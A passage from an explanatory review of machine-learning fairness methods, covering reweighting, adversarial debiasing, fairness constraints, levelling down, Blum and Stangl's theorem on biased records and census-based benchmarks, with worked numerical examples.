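| Rejected, group A | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Hired, group B | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Rejected, group B | 0.7 | 0.775 |

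A leading method of constrained training therefore works by repeatedly reweighting the data. Agarwal and colleagues note that their search over multipliers can reproduce the exact weights from reweighing, though only when it searches for equalized odds. A high enough multiplier also changes labels. Once λ passes 0.4, the discount for group B exceeds 1, so the penalty for accepting someone whom the firm rejected becomes negative, and that person's record enters the next round as a hire, much as in massaging.

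So data correction and constrained training are less distinct than the usual classification suggests. The practical difference is that reweighing stops once the data are balanced, while the reductions approach continues until the model's decisions are balanced.

### Adversarial training

Madras and colleagues trained a representation of the data to hide group membership from an adversary, a second network that tries to guess it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applies the adversary to the model's output instead. If group A tends to get higher scores, the adversary can use the scores to guess who belongs to group A. The two networks train together, and the model learns to make accurate predictions from which the adversary cannot recover the group.

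The adversary's inputs and training data determine which definition of fairness the method targets. If the adversary receives only the score, the target is demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the target is equalized odds, because the score then helps it predict the group only by adding information that the outcome does not already provide. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people whose true outcome is positive.

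Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss, and a the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the predictor's parameters. At each step the predictor moves against

g − (the part of g that lies along a) − α × a

The first term lowers the prediction error. The second removes any part of that step that would affect the adversary, so that reducing the error does not also help the adversary. The third makes the adversary's task harder, with a strength set by α, which plays a role similar to λ.

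In a small experiment with invented data, the predictor received a person's group and a noisy measurement correlated with the group. Ordinary training gave each input a weight of 0.7. Training with the adversary gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, so the model used the group to cancel the measurement's effect as a proxy for it. Deleting the group from the data would have left that proxy effect in place.

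Zhang and colleagues proved that if training converges and the adversary can do no better than guess, the predictor satisfies the chosen definition of fairness. However, they acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the conditions for converging to such a point. Their first models were meant to satisfy equalized odds but often ended up closer to demographic parity. They fixed this by gradually increasing α while reducing the predictor's step size, and they warn that the wrong settings quickly make training diverge.

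### Large neural networks

Developers rarely train a large network from scratch to make it fairer. Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* that developers can impose the constraint while fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further.

Developers can impose a fairness constraint on a chatbot through its reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Any skew in those people's preferences can pass through the reward model into the chatbot. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, therefore train the reward model with a Lagrangian whose multipliers adjust as training proceeds. Comparing every pair among twenty groups would take 190 comparisons,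 so they compare each group only with one reference group, which takes 19. As a result, two other groups may differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. They also prove that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer language model.

Their "demographic parity", though, requires the reward model to agree with people's recorded choices equally strongly for every group. This is closer to equal accuracy than to equal acceptance rates, so a reward model that reproduced prejudiced choices equally faithfully for every group would satisfy it.

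If the developer of a model that generates text or images requires only that each group appears in the output in the right proportion, the quality of the output can still differ between groups. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) reports that these proportions are almost unrelated to how good the output is for each group. Balancing the groups' training losses did not reliably fix the quality gaps either. Only min–max training, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off, consistently narrowed the gaps for both images and text. The output for the best-served group typically got worse as a result.

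Larger models also make the optimisation harder. One way to balance accuracy and fairness is to compare the directions in which each would move the parameters, and look for a step that improves both. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) explains that this method needs exact gradients, but developers train language models on small random batches, which give only estimates. It adds that the comparison may become less informative with millions of parameters. Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with guarantees for constrained training of neural networks in general.

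Many organisations cannot use any of these methods because they rent a commercial model and have no access to its weights. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) presents a method for adjusting the outputs of such models instead.

### Constraints that fail on new data

A fairness constraint is guaranteed to hold only for the people in the training data. Even if the firm had chosen its model without looking at its 600 and 400 records, the gap in those records would typically differ by chance from the gap in the wider population by about 3 points. Training makes this worse because it favours models whose gap happens to be small in this sample. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) concludes that developers should expect slight violations of the constraint on new people, even when they come from the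 same population. As a remedy, it proposes fitting the model on one part of the data and choosing the multiplier on the other.

Large networks are more vulnerable to overfitting a fairness constraint. They can often reproduce every training label, and a model with no errors in either group trivially satisfies equalized odds on the training data. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) makes this point and adds that a network may overfit the constraint even when the developer imposes it on separate data.

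In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training and three fairness penalties on the COMPAS data. In every case the fairness gap was wider on new people than in training, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties slightly reduced this discrepancy between training and new data, but others increased it, sometimes doubling it. Even then, the gap on new people can be smaller than under ordinary training, because a penalty can shrink the gap in training by more than the discrepancy grows.

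Small groups are the main weakness of training with a fairness constraint. Laakom and colleagues' limit on the discrepancy contains the term 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group. With 1,000 people, this term is about five times larger for a split of 950 and 50 than for an even split. The guarantees from Agarwal and colleagues and from Choi and colleagues contain similar terms, so more computing time cannot make up for having too few people in a group.

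### Missing group data and impossible targets

All four methods require the group of each training example. Only threshold adjustment also requires the group of every new applicant, so constrained training can be easier to use. But many organisations never record race or religion, and Agarwal and colleagues left training without such data as an open problem. One workaround is to infer the group with another model, which Choi and colleagues allow for, but errors in the inference can hide part of the gap between groups. If the firm assigned a random 10% of each group to the wrong one, its 30-point gap would appear to be about 24 points.

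The developer may also impose constraints that no useful model, or no model at all, can satisfy. Demographic parity alone is always achievable, since a model that rejects everyone satisfies it. When base rates differ between groups, only useless models satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Some other combinations cannot be satisfied by any model, and the multiplier then rises to the maximum the developer has set and stays there. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty when the fairness definitions contradict each other. Choi and colleagues aim for a small gap because eliminating it entirely is often infeasible.

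### Levelling down

A constraint on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates doesn't specify how the gap must close, so a model can meet it by accepting fewer people from both groups. The earlier model, whose only input is whether an applicant holds a certificate, accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B even after reweighing. Under a constraint with a 5-point tolerance, the most accurate solution is to accept each certificate holder with a probability of 1/12 and reject everyone else. Acceptance falls to 6.7% in group A and 1.7% in group B, which meets the constraint but leaves both groups worse off.

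A firm that needs 380 people would add that number as a second condition. The best model would then accept 40% of group A and 35% of group B. But to do so, it would accept 42% of certificate holders and 33% of everyone else, which is close to choosing at random.

Something similar happens with real data. Zafar and colleagues trained models to predict which of a bank's clients would take out a term deposit, with clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. The constrained models equalised the rates only by moving younger and older clients from "yes" to "no", because that reduced accuracy the least. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes, their adversary made the error rates for men and women almost equal. The model correctly identified 327 high-earning women, up from 325, and 1,840 high-earning men, down from 2,062.

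Philosophers call this levelling down and use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted this strict egalitarianism by default, to the point where enforcing group fairness causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

Developers can rule out some of this harm. Zafar and colleagues tested a version that forbids the model to reject anyone from the favoured group whom the ordinary model accepted. It reached equal rates by accepting more people from both groups, but lost more accuracy. Min–max training doesn't reward needlessly making the best-served group worse off, because doing so doesn't lower the loss of the group with the highest loss.

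Levelling down one group can sometimes help another. If a firm has a fixed number of interviews, a place that someone in group A loses can go to someone in group B. But making diagnoses less accurate for one group of patients helps nobody in the other.

### The Goodhart's law objection

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue that fairness measures are particularly prone to this because they are simple stand-ins for complicated moral ideas. Equal acceptance rates may be good evidence that a firm treats people fairly when nobody is targeting them. A training procedure that targets equal rates will produce them in whatever way reduces accuracy least, which makes them much weaker evidence of how the firm treats people.

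One of their examples is a model that selects patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects. The disease is equally common in both groups, but it more often has no symptoms in one of them, so the model finds fewer cases there. Demographic parity would require doctors to treat more people in that group, without any evidence about which of them are ill. Some healthy people in the group that the constraint was supposed to protect would suffer the side effects.

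The objection does not rule out every constraint. Weerts and colleagues also describe a firm whose appraisals mark down every member of one group by roughly the same amount. Lowering that group's threshold to match undoes the bias directly. The cases differ in whether the developer knows what caused the gap, and whether the correction reverses that cause and gives people something that benefits them, none of which a training procedure can check.

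A model trained without the constraint is also subject to Goodhart's law, because it too optimises a measure, its agreement with the recorded labels. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted costs well but underestimated how ill Black patients were. The objection is therefore better understood as a reason not to judge a model only by the quantity it was trained on.

Two recent results support this reading. In a test on census employment data, Choi and colleagues constrained the demographic parity gap and reduced it from 0.037 to 0.007, but the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.11. Kliachkin and colleagues constrained the difference between two racial groups' average losses. The algorithm that met this constraint best left each group's acceptance rate 10.3 points from the average of the two rates on new data, compared with 9.8 points after ordinary training.

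## When is each approach the right one?

The reductions approach imposes a fairness constraint by reweighting the data, so constraining a model and correcting its data can produce much the same result, though they can also lead to opposite decisions from the same records. The right choice depends on how the records came to be wrong, and not all researchers agree that the records are the main problem.

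### Is bias a data problem?

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated photo of Barack Obama to PULSE, a model from Duke University that generates sharp faces from blurred ones. PULSE produced a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the training photos showed mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

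In the exchange, which the online magazine The Gradient collected, LeCun replied that he had not meant that data were the only cause of bias. He listed others, including a model's features, architecture and objective and the way people use it. But he argued that data are the main source because modern systems learn their features from raw inputs. He said the most efficient remedy is to show the model each category of example equally often. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that this remedy is itself an algorithmic choice. Gebru made a broader objection, saying in a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics.

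Sara Hooker argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that design choices can also cause or worsen disparities. Her examples include how long developers train a model and whether they use differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the data. Both can affect the model's accuracy for groups with few examples. Correcting the data also requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have them labelled throughout the dataset. *Bias in the Machine?*, which discusses Hooker's argument, notes that developers rarely meet these conditions.

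These are good reasons to consider more than the data when a model works badly for a small group. They help less with the hypothetical firm's problem, because the firm can't find out which of its past rejections were wrong by changing how long it trains the model.

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, criticise researchers for treating historical data as a neutral picture of the world and fairness as a metric that a model can satisfy. One of their examples is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Judges have several aims in sentencing, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, but only the risk of reoffending has the kind of data a model needs. A score for that risk may lead judges to give it more weight, which would change sentencing policy without public debate. Neither cleaner data nor equal error rates would undo that change. Green and Hu conclude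 that adopting such tools should involve democratic deliberation as much as technical analysis.

No one can calculate what the aims of a court or a firm should be. But once people have settled on an aim and on a view of what the records measure, they can work out which corrections follow.

### Two assumptions about the records

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the beliefs behind a correction from the correction itself. It describes three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision should ideally depend on, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what the decision-maker can measure, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who claims a decision is fair has to assume something about it.

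One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get". It holds that measurement barely distorts the differences between people. For any two people x and y,

|true distance(x, y) − observed distance(x, y)| ≤ ε

where ε is small. A decision-maker who accepts this can be fair to individuals by treating people with similar records similarly.

The other assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter. Any large gap between groups in the records must then come from how people were measured. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. As an example, they cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

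For the firm, which hired 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the two assumptions lead to different policies. If what it sees is what it gets, it should leave the records alone, because forcing equal rates would mean rejecting stronger candidates from group A for weaker ones from group B. If the groups are equal, the 30-point gap is an error, and a model that reproduces it discriminates. Friedler and colleagues proved that equal treatment of groups guarantees non-discrimination under the second assumption. They also showed that each policy goes wrong when the other policy's assumption is true.

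The records may also exaggerate a real difference between the groups. Suppose 50% of group A and 35% of group B are suited to the job. Leaving the records uncorrected would then be unfair to group B, and requiring equal rates would be unfair to group A. Friedler and colleagues accept that structural bias can exaggerate a real difference, but they expect people who suspect such bias to assume in practice that the groups are equal, since nobody knows how large the real difference is.

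The second assumption, that the groups are equal, supports correcting either the data or the model. Friedler and colleagues describe methods that change the training data, such as quantile repair, as attempts to reconstruct the construct space under this assumption. A demographic parity constraint also relies on it. The firm can therefore use their framework to help decide whether to aim for equal rates, but not whether to pursue them through the data or the model.

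### Do unjust causes justify equal rates?

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". The groups may really differ at the time of the decision, but for reasons outside people's control, such as bad schools. On this reading, the decision-maker should treat the groups as if they were equal.

However, an unjust cause does not by itself justify equal rates. Suppose discrimination has left group B with smaller savings, so fewer of its members could repay a loan. Approving both groups at the same rate would give loans to people who are likely to default, and a default would leave them worse off. In medicine, an unjust cause can be a reason for unequal rates. If poor care has made one group sicker, admitting the same proportion of each group to a treatment programme would leave more sick people untreated in that group.

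Criminal sentencing is different because it imposes a harm. Green and Hu argue that when courts base sentences on predictions of reoffending, even accurate ones, they punish Black defendants for having lived in conditions that centuries of discrimination produced. This is a strong reason not to base sentences on such predictions, but it doesn't show that courts should use the same scores with equalised rates.

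Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asked at what point in a person's life society should level the playing field. If hiring is that point, the firm should ignore differences between applicants that come from bad schools. If schools and training colleges should do the levelling, the firm may judge applicants by what they can do now.

### A theorem about biased records

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked which correction, when one group's records are biased, leads training back to the rule that makes the fewest errors on real people. They call this rule the Bayes optimal classifier, but we will call it the right rule. They considered only accuracy and set aside the moral case for equality.

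Their answer depends on several assumptions:

- The right rule may use different features in each group, but it accepts the same share of both.
- A person's true outcome differs from the right rule's decision with probability η, called the noise. It is below 1/2 and the same for everyone. Together with the first assumption, this gives the groups equal base rates.
- The records of group A are accurate. In group B, records may go missing and positive labels may become negative. The chance of either depends only on the person's true outcome, and not on any other feature.
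- The developer has unlimited data, and the model can tell the groups apart.

A new example has 540 people in group A and 360 in group B. In group A, the best sign that someone is suitable is a degree, and in group B it is an apprenticeship. Half of each group have their group's credential. The noise is 1/3, so two thirds of the people with the credential are suitable and one third of those without it are. The right rule is to accept people who have their group's credential.

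Now suppose only a third of the suitable people in group B appear in the firm's records, perhaps because the others found work elsewhere.

| People | Suitable / unsuitable in reality | Suitable / unsuitable in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, with degree | 180 / 90 | 180 / 90 |
| Group A, without degree | 90 / 180 | 90 / 180 |
| Group B, with apprenticeship | 120 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Group B, without apprenticeship | 60 / 120 | 20 / 120 |

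With ordinary training, the model learns the right rule for group A. But in group B's records, unsuitable people outnumber suitable ones even among those with an apprenticeship, so the model makes the fewest errors by rejecting the whole group.

Reweighting solves this problem. Suitable and unsuitable people are equally common in group A's records, but group B's contain 60 suitable and 180 unsuitable people, so Blum and Stangl would give each suitable person in group B a weight of 3. Among those with an apprenticeship, suitable people then count as 120 against 60 unsuitable ones, so the model accepts them all. Among those without one, suitable people count as 60 against 120, so the model rejects them all. Any weight between 1.5 and 6 leads to the same decisions.

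An equal opportunity constraint also works, and it doesn't require an estimate of how many records are missing. The table shows how four models perform on the biased records.

| Model | Errors | True positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule for A, reject all of B | 240 | 67% / 0% |
| Right rule for both groups | 260 | 67% / 67% |
| Reject everyone | 330 | 0% / 0% |
| Accept everyone | 450 | 100% / 100% |

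The first model makes the fewest errors, but it violates the constraint because its true positive rates differ between the groups. If the model rejected all of group B, it would also have to reject all of group A, which would cause too many errors. The right rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased records, because the missing people were just as likely to have an apprenticeship as the suitable people who remained.

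On the real population, the right rule makes 300 errors and the unconstrained model makes 360. A fairness constraint can therefore make a model more accurate, if we measure accuracy against the truth instead of the biased records.

Blum and Stangl proved that this works whenever two conditions hold. Let r be group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ the shares of its suitable and unsuitable members who remain in the records, and ν the share of its remaining suitable members whom the records label unsuitable. The conditions are

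(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first ensures that the right rule makes fewer errors on the biased records than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Any other model that satisfies the constraint makes at least as many errors as some mixture of these three, so it cannot make fewer than the right rule.

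Both conditions are easier to meet when group B is small, because group A's accurate records then dominate. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below 1/3, the constraint recovers the right rule no matter how many of group B's records are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correct records of each kind remain.

### Why a demographic parity constraint can fail

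Blum and Stangl's reweighting equalises the share of positive labels in each group's records. In the example, a demographic parity constraint, which equalises the share of positive decisions, does not achieve the same result.

The right rule accepts half of group A. In group B's records, only 100 of the 240 people have an apprenticeship, because most of the missing people had one. The right rule therefore accepts 42% of the group B people in the records, which violates the constraint. The most accurate model that satisfies it accepts everyone in group B with an apprenticeship and one in seven of those without. When the firm applies this model to real applicants, it accepts 57% of group B and 50% of group A, so the constraint doesn't produce the equal rates it was meant to guarantee.

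Reweighting avoids this problem because it changes how much the labels count and then finds the most accurate rule, without requiring the model to accept a fixed share of an incomplete list of people. If the firm had kept a full list of applicants and measured acceptance rates on it, the right rule would satisfy demographic parity.

The results are different when nobody is missing but some labels are wrong. Suppose the firm marked a random half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable. Reweighting and equal opportunity still recover the right rule, but equalized odds, which would have worked when people were missing, now fails. Of the people recorded as unsuitable, the right rule accepts 33% in group A but 44% in group B, because some of those in group B are really suitable people with apprenticeships, and the constraint counts accepting them as a mistake.

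Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity in this case, but they seem to be wrong. Changing labels removes nobody from the records, so the right rule still accepts half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. With these numbers, it is also the most accurate model that does so.

### When reweighting fails and a constraint succeeds

Reweighting needs a visible gap between groups to correct, and two kinds of bias can hide that gap by offsetting each other. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is suitable and the right rule identifies them perfectly. Suppose group B has 360 people, 90 suitable and 270 unsuitable. Only 90 of the unsuitable people apply, perhaps because a training scheme screens out the rest. Managers then mark half of the suitable people as unsuitable. As a result, 45 of the 180 applicants are marked suitable, which is still a quarter, so reweighting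 has no gap to correct.

The records now contain 180 people from group B, and 45 of them (25%) have a positive label. Group A has the same rate, so there is nothing to reweight. But among the 90 people whom the right rule would accept, 45 have a positive label and 45 a negative one. Rejecting all of group B therefore causes no more errors than using the right rule.

Slightly more bias breaks the tie in favor of rejecting everybody. If only a fifth of the unsuitable people apply and the managers mislabel 60% of the suitable ones, the share of positive labels is still 25%. But the right rule now makes 54 errors on group B's records, while rejecting everybody makes 36, so a model trained on the "balanced" data rejects the whole group.

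An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. In an example where group A has 540 people, 135 of them suitable, a model that rejected everyone in both groups would make 171 errors on the records. The right rule makes only 54 errors and accepts everyone with a positive label in both groups, so constrained training selects it.

Another advantage of the constraint is that the firm doesn't need to know which kind of bias affected its records. Reweighting requires weights that match the exact form of the bias, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge as a general concern about the method.

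### Wider versions of the theorem

The original proof assumes a very simple setting. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends it by considering the score that an ideal model would give each person. In the first example, people in group B with an apprenticeship should score 0.67 and those without one 0.33. In the biased records, these scores fall to 0.40 and 0.14. The bias lowers the scores but preserves their order, so a cut-off for group B between 0.14 and 0.40 still gives the right rule. Reweighting and the equal opportunity constraint both effectively move the cut-off into that range, and threshold adjustment could do so directly.

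Sharma and Deshpande used this approach to prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the noise can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit and the base rates remain equal.

Another version covers any population but allows the model to leave uncertain cases undecided. The equal opportunity constraint then recovers the right decisions for everyone else, provided those decisions satisfy equal opportunity. A further version allows any type of model whose best rule would stay the same if the scores shifted a little. It is less useful than it sounds because it requires suitable and unsuitable people to be missing from the training data at nearly the same rate.

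Sharma and Deshpande also derived conditions for a demographic parity constraint. The conditions appear to contradict Blum and Stangl's example of missing people, but they follow if one measures acceptance rates on the original population instead of the surviving records.

Finally, they found that repeated rounds of bias act like one larger round. This matters because the constraint can fail abruptly. In the example with degrees and apprenticeships, it works as long as fewer than 62.5% of the suitable people in group B have the wrong label. If the firm mislabelled 20% of those still correctly labelled in each round, the mislabelled share would reach 59% after four rounds and 67% after five. From the fifth round on, the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint would reject everybody in both groups.

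### When the assumptions fail

Equal base rates are the most important assumption. Suppose half of group A and 20% of group B really are suitable, the records are accurate and the noise is 10%. The most accurate rule then finds 90% of the suitable people in group A but only 56% of those in group B. Because suitable people are rarer in group B, a larger share of them lack the usual signs. This rule violates equal opportunity, so imposing that constraint makes the model less accurate. Reweighting group B to match group A would also be a mistake, since the records are already accurate.

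The theorem assumes a version of "we're all equal" and shows what follows from that assumption, so the firm cannot use the theorem to determine whether its groups are equal.

Real discrimination may also depend on people's features. Suppose the firm lost two thirds of the suitable people in group B who had an apprenticeship, but none of those without one. The records then contain 40 suitable people with an apprenticeship and 60 without. The right rule accepts only 40% of the recorded suitable people in group B, compared with 67% in group A, so it violates equal opportunity. To satisfy the constraint, the model also accepts four in nine of the people in group B without an apprenticeship, most of whom are unsuitable. In total, it accepts 72% of the group.

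Reweighting does better here. Each suitable person in group B gets a weight of 1.8, so among people with an apprenticeship, the suitable count as 72 against 60 unsuitable, and among those without one, the suitable count as 108 against 120. The model then learns the right rule. But if the firm had lost four fifths of the suitable people with an apprenticeship, people with one would score lower than people without one. No single weight or cut-off could then restore the right order, so the firm would have to find out who was missing.

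Unlimited data is another strong assumption. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built a tool that adds known biases to artificial data and checks whether a correction recovers the right rule. They tested an equalized odds constraint, which should work when suitable people are missing from the data. Group B made up 20% of the population and the noise was 0.4. The table shows how often the constrained model agreed with the right rule on new people, averaged over all levels of bias.

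| Training examples | Agreement with the right rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positive cases removed, the model agreed with the right rule on only about 64% of group B. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than constrained training when 20% or fewer of the positive cases were missing. The model had seven parameters, and a larger model would probably need more data. When Akpinar and colleagues gave the groups different base rates, constrained training generally failed to recover the right rule even with 30,000 examples.

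If a firm has a few hundred records and the bias is mild, a fairness constraint that is correct in theory may do more harm than good.

### Which biases do the most damage?

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured how much each kind of bias matters on real data. In seven datasets, they biased the training records of the disadvantaged group, in some runs by removing members at random and in others by changing positive labels to negative. They then tested the models on records they had left unchanged. The models did not receive the protected attribute as a feature.

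The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, for five of their eight comparisons.

| Data and groups | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
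| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Under-representation made little difference. On the census data, relabelling a fifth of the high-income women as low-income widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training set. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation and that wrong labels are more dangerous.

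Ceccon and colleagues' finding does not contradict Blum and Stangl's. In Blum and Stangl's example, only suitable people were missing from the data, which changed the balance of positive and negative labels. Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of their label, which leaves that balance intact. Their finding also depends on the groups being similar enough for a model trained on one to work for the other. A firm has little reason to rely on it if its best candidates have degrees in one group and apprenticeships in the other, or if its records leave out mainly the successful members of a group.

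Adding more people from a disadvantaged group may not help if their labels are bad. With 20% of positive labels changed, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so this is weak evidence for leaving anybody out. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to excuse a lack of inclusion. They recommend using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups first for testing models, because the problem won't show up in a test set that has the same bias as the training set.

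Proxies explain much of the variation between datasets. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other features, and measured how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 for the chest X-rays and 0.93 for sex in the census data, but only about 0.69 for COMPAS and 0.68 for the employment data.

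A small gap in true positive rates between groups does not prove that the labels are correct. When the data contains strong proxies for group membership, a model can learn to associate negative labels with one group and apply them only to that group. With weak proxies, wrong labels for one group affect predictions for the other as well. On the employment data, they lowered the true positive rate of both groups, so the gap hardly widened even though the model became worse for everybody.

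### Can a developer diagnose the bias?

All of this would be easier to use if developers could tell which bias they had. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a short summary of a dataset that needs no outside information. It contains three measures:

- Representation is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Separation compares how well a model can tell positive from negative cases in the two groups, since random errors in one group's labels make its cases harder to separate.
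- Proxy strength is the score of the model that guesses people's group.

When Ceccon and colleagues added one kind of bias at a time, the measure matching that bias usually rose and the other two stayed roughly level. On COMPAS, though, wrong labels barely changed the measure of separation.

The profile can also help in choosing a remedy. With marital status as the protected attribute, the census data had strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap between the groups. The employment data had weak proxies, and the same step barely reduced the gap. Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as a first version. It has no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now it is most useful for comparing datasets.

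The measure of separation, like the label-correction method Fair-OBNC, relies on biased labels being harder to predict, so it could miss consistent prejudice. Ceccon and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased records from accurate records of groups that really differ.

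## Which approach does better in experiments?

Blum and Stangl proved which corrections work when someone knows how the records went wrong. Researchers who test corrections on real data usually measure only how much accuracy a model loses as the gap between groups shrinks. By that measure, applying a separate cut-off for each group to the scores of the most accurate model available has usually worked at least as well on tabular data as data correction or constrained training. It has also required far less computation, though the law may not allow it.

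### The census benchmark

For years, much of the evidence came from one small dataset, UCI Adult, which holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the dataset by the time *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined its origins and found that $50,000 was an odd threshold. It was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few people in these two groups earned more than $50,000, a standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for the whole dataset (85%).

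Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes so they could change the income threshold. They applied Zemel and colleagues' fair representations, the reductions approach and threshold adjustment. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than near $50,000. Researchers who tested only the original task would have underestimated this loss.

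As a replacement, they built five tasks from the American Community Survey, a compulsory annual survey of about 3.5 million US households. The last column gives the accuracy of gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and tends to do well on tabular data.

| Prediction task | Records, 2018 | Always guessing the commoner answer | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
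| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance, among people on low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

On the income task, the effect of the same correction varied widely by state. Fair representations reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A model with equal acceptance rates in the state where it was trained could have unequal rates elsewhere, although the gaps varied much less from year to year.

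A developer also has to choose the population in which the rates should be equal. Ding and colleagues compared one national correction with a separate correction for each state. The gap is the difference between white and Black people's acceptance rates, in percentage points.

| Method | National: accuracy / gap | By state: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81.7% / 17.7 | 82.8% / 16.9 |
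| Fair representations | 78.7% / 16.6 | 79.4% / 14.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% / 0.3 | 80.2% / −0.6 |

At the national level, fair representations lowered accuracy by 3 points and narrowed the gap by about 1 point, while threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and nearly closed the gap.

A newer dataset, 30 times larger, did not shrink the gap in true positive rates. In the 1994 data, an ordinary model identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000 and 46.5% of the Black people who did, a gap of 11.5 points. With 1.6 million records from 2018, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. The two gaps are hard to compare because about 37% of the people in the newer data earned more than $50,000, compared with about 24% in 1994, and Ding and colleagues' results show that gaps depend on the income threshold.

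IBM reported a tenfold cut in errors for darker-skinned women after it collected more varied photographs for its face recognition system. Such a large improvement was possible because a good enough model can recognise nearly every face. By contrast, nobody can predict income perfectly from ten facts on a census form, so some errors will always remain. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated model cannot have the same error rates for all of them.

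### Eleven thousand models

Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on their datasets. Cruz and Hardt tested this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that showed how to find the best thresholds for equalized odds, so comparisons by other researchers are a useful check.

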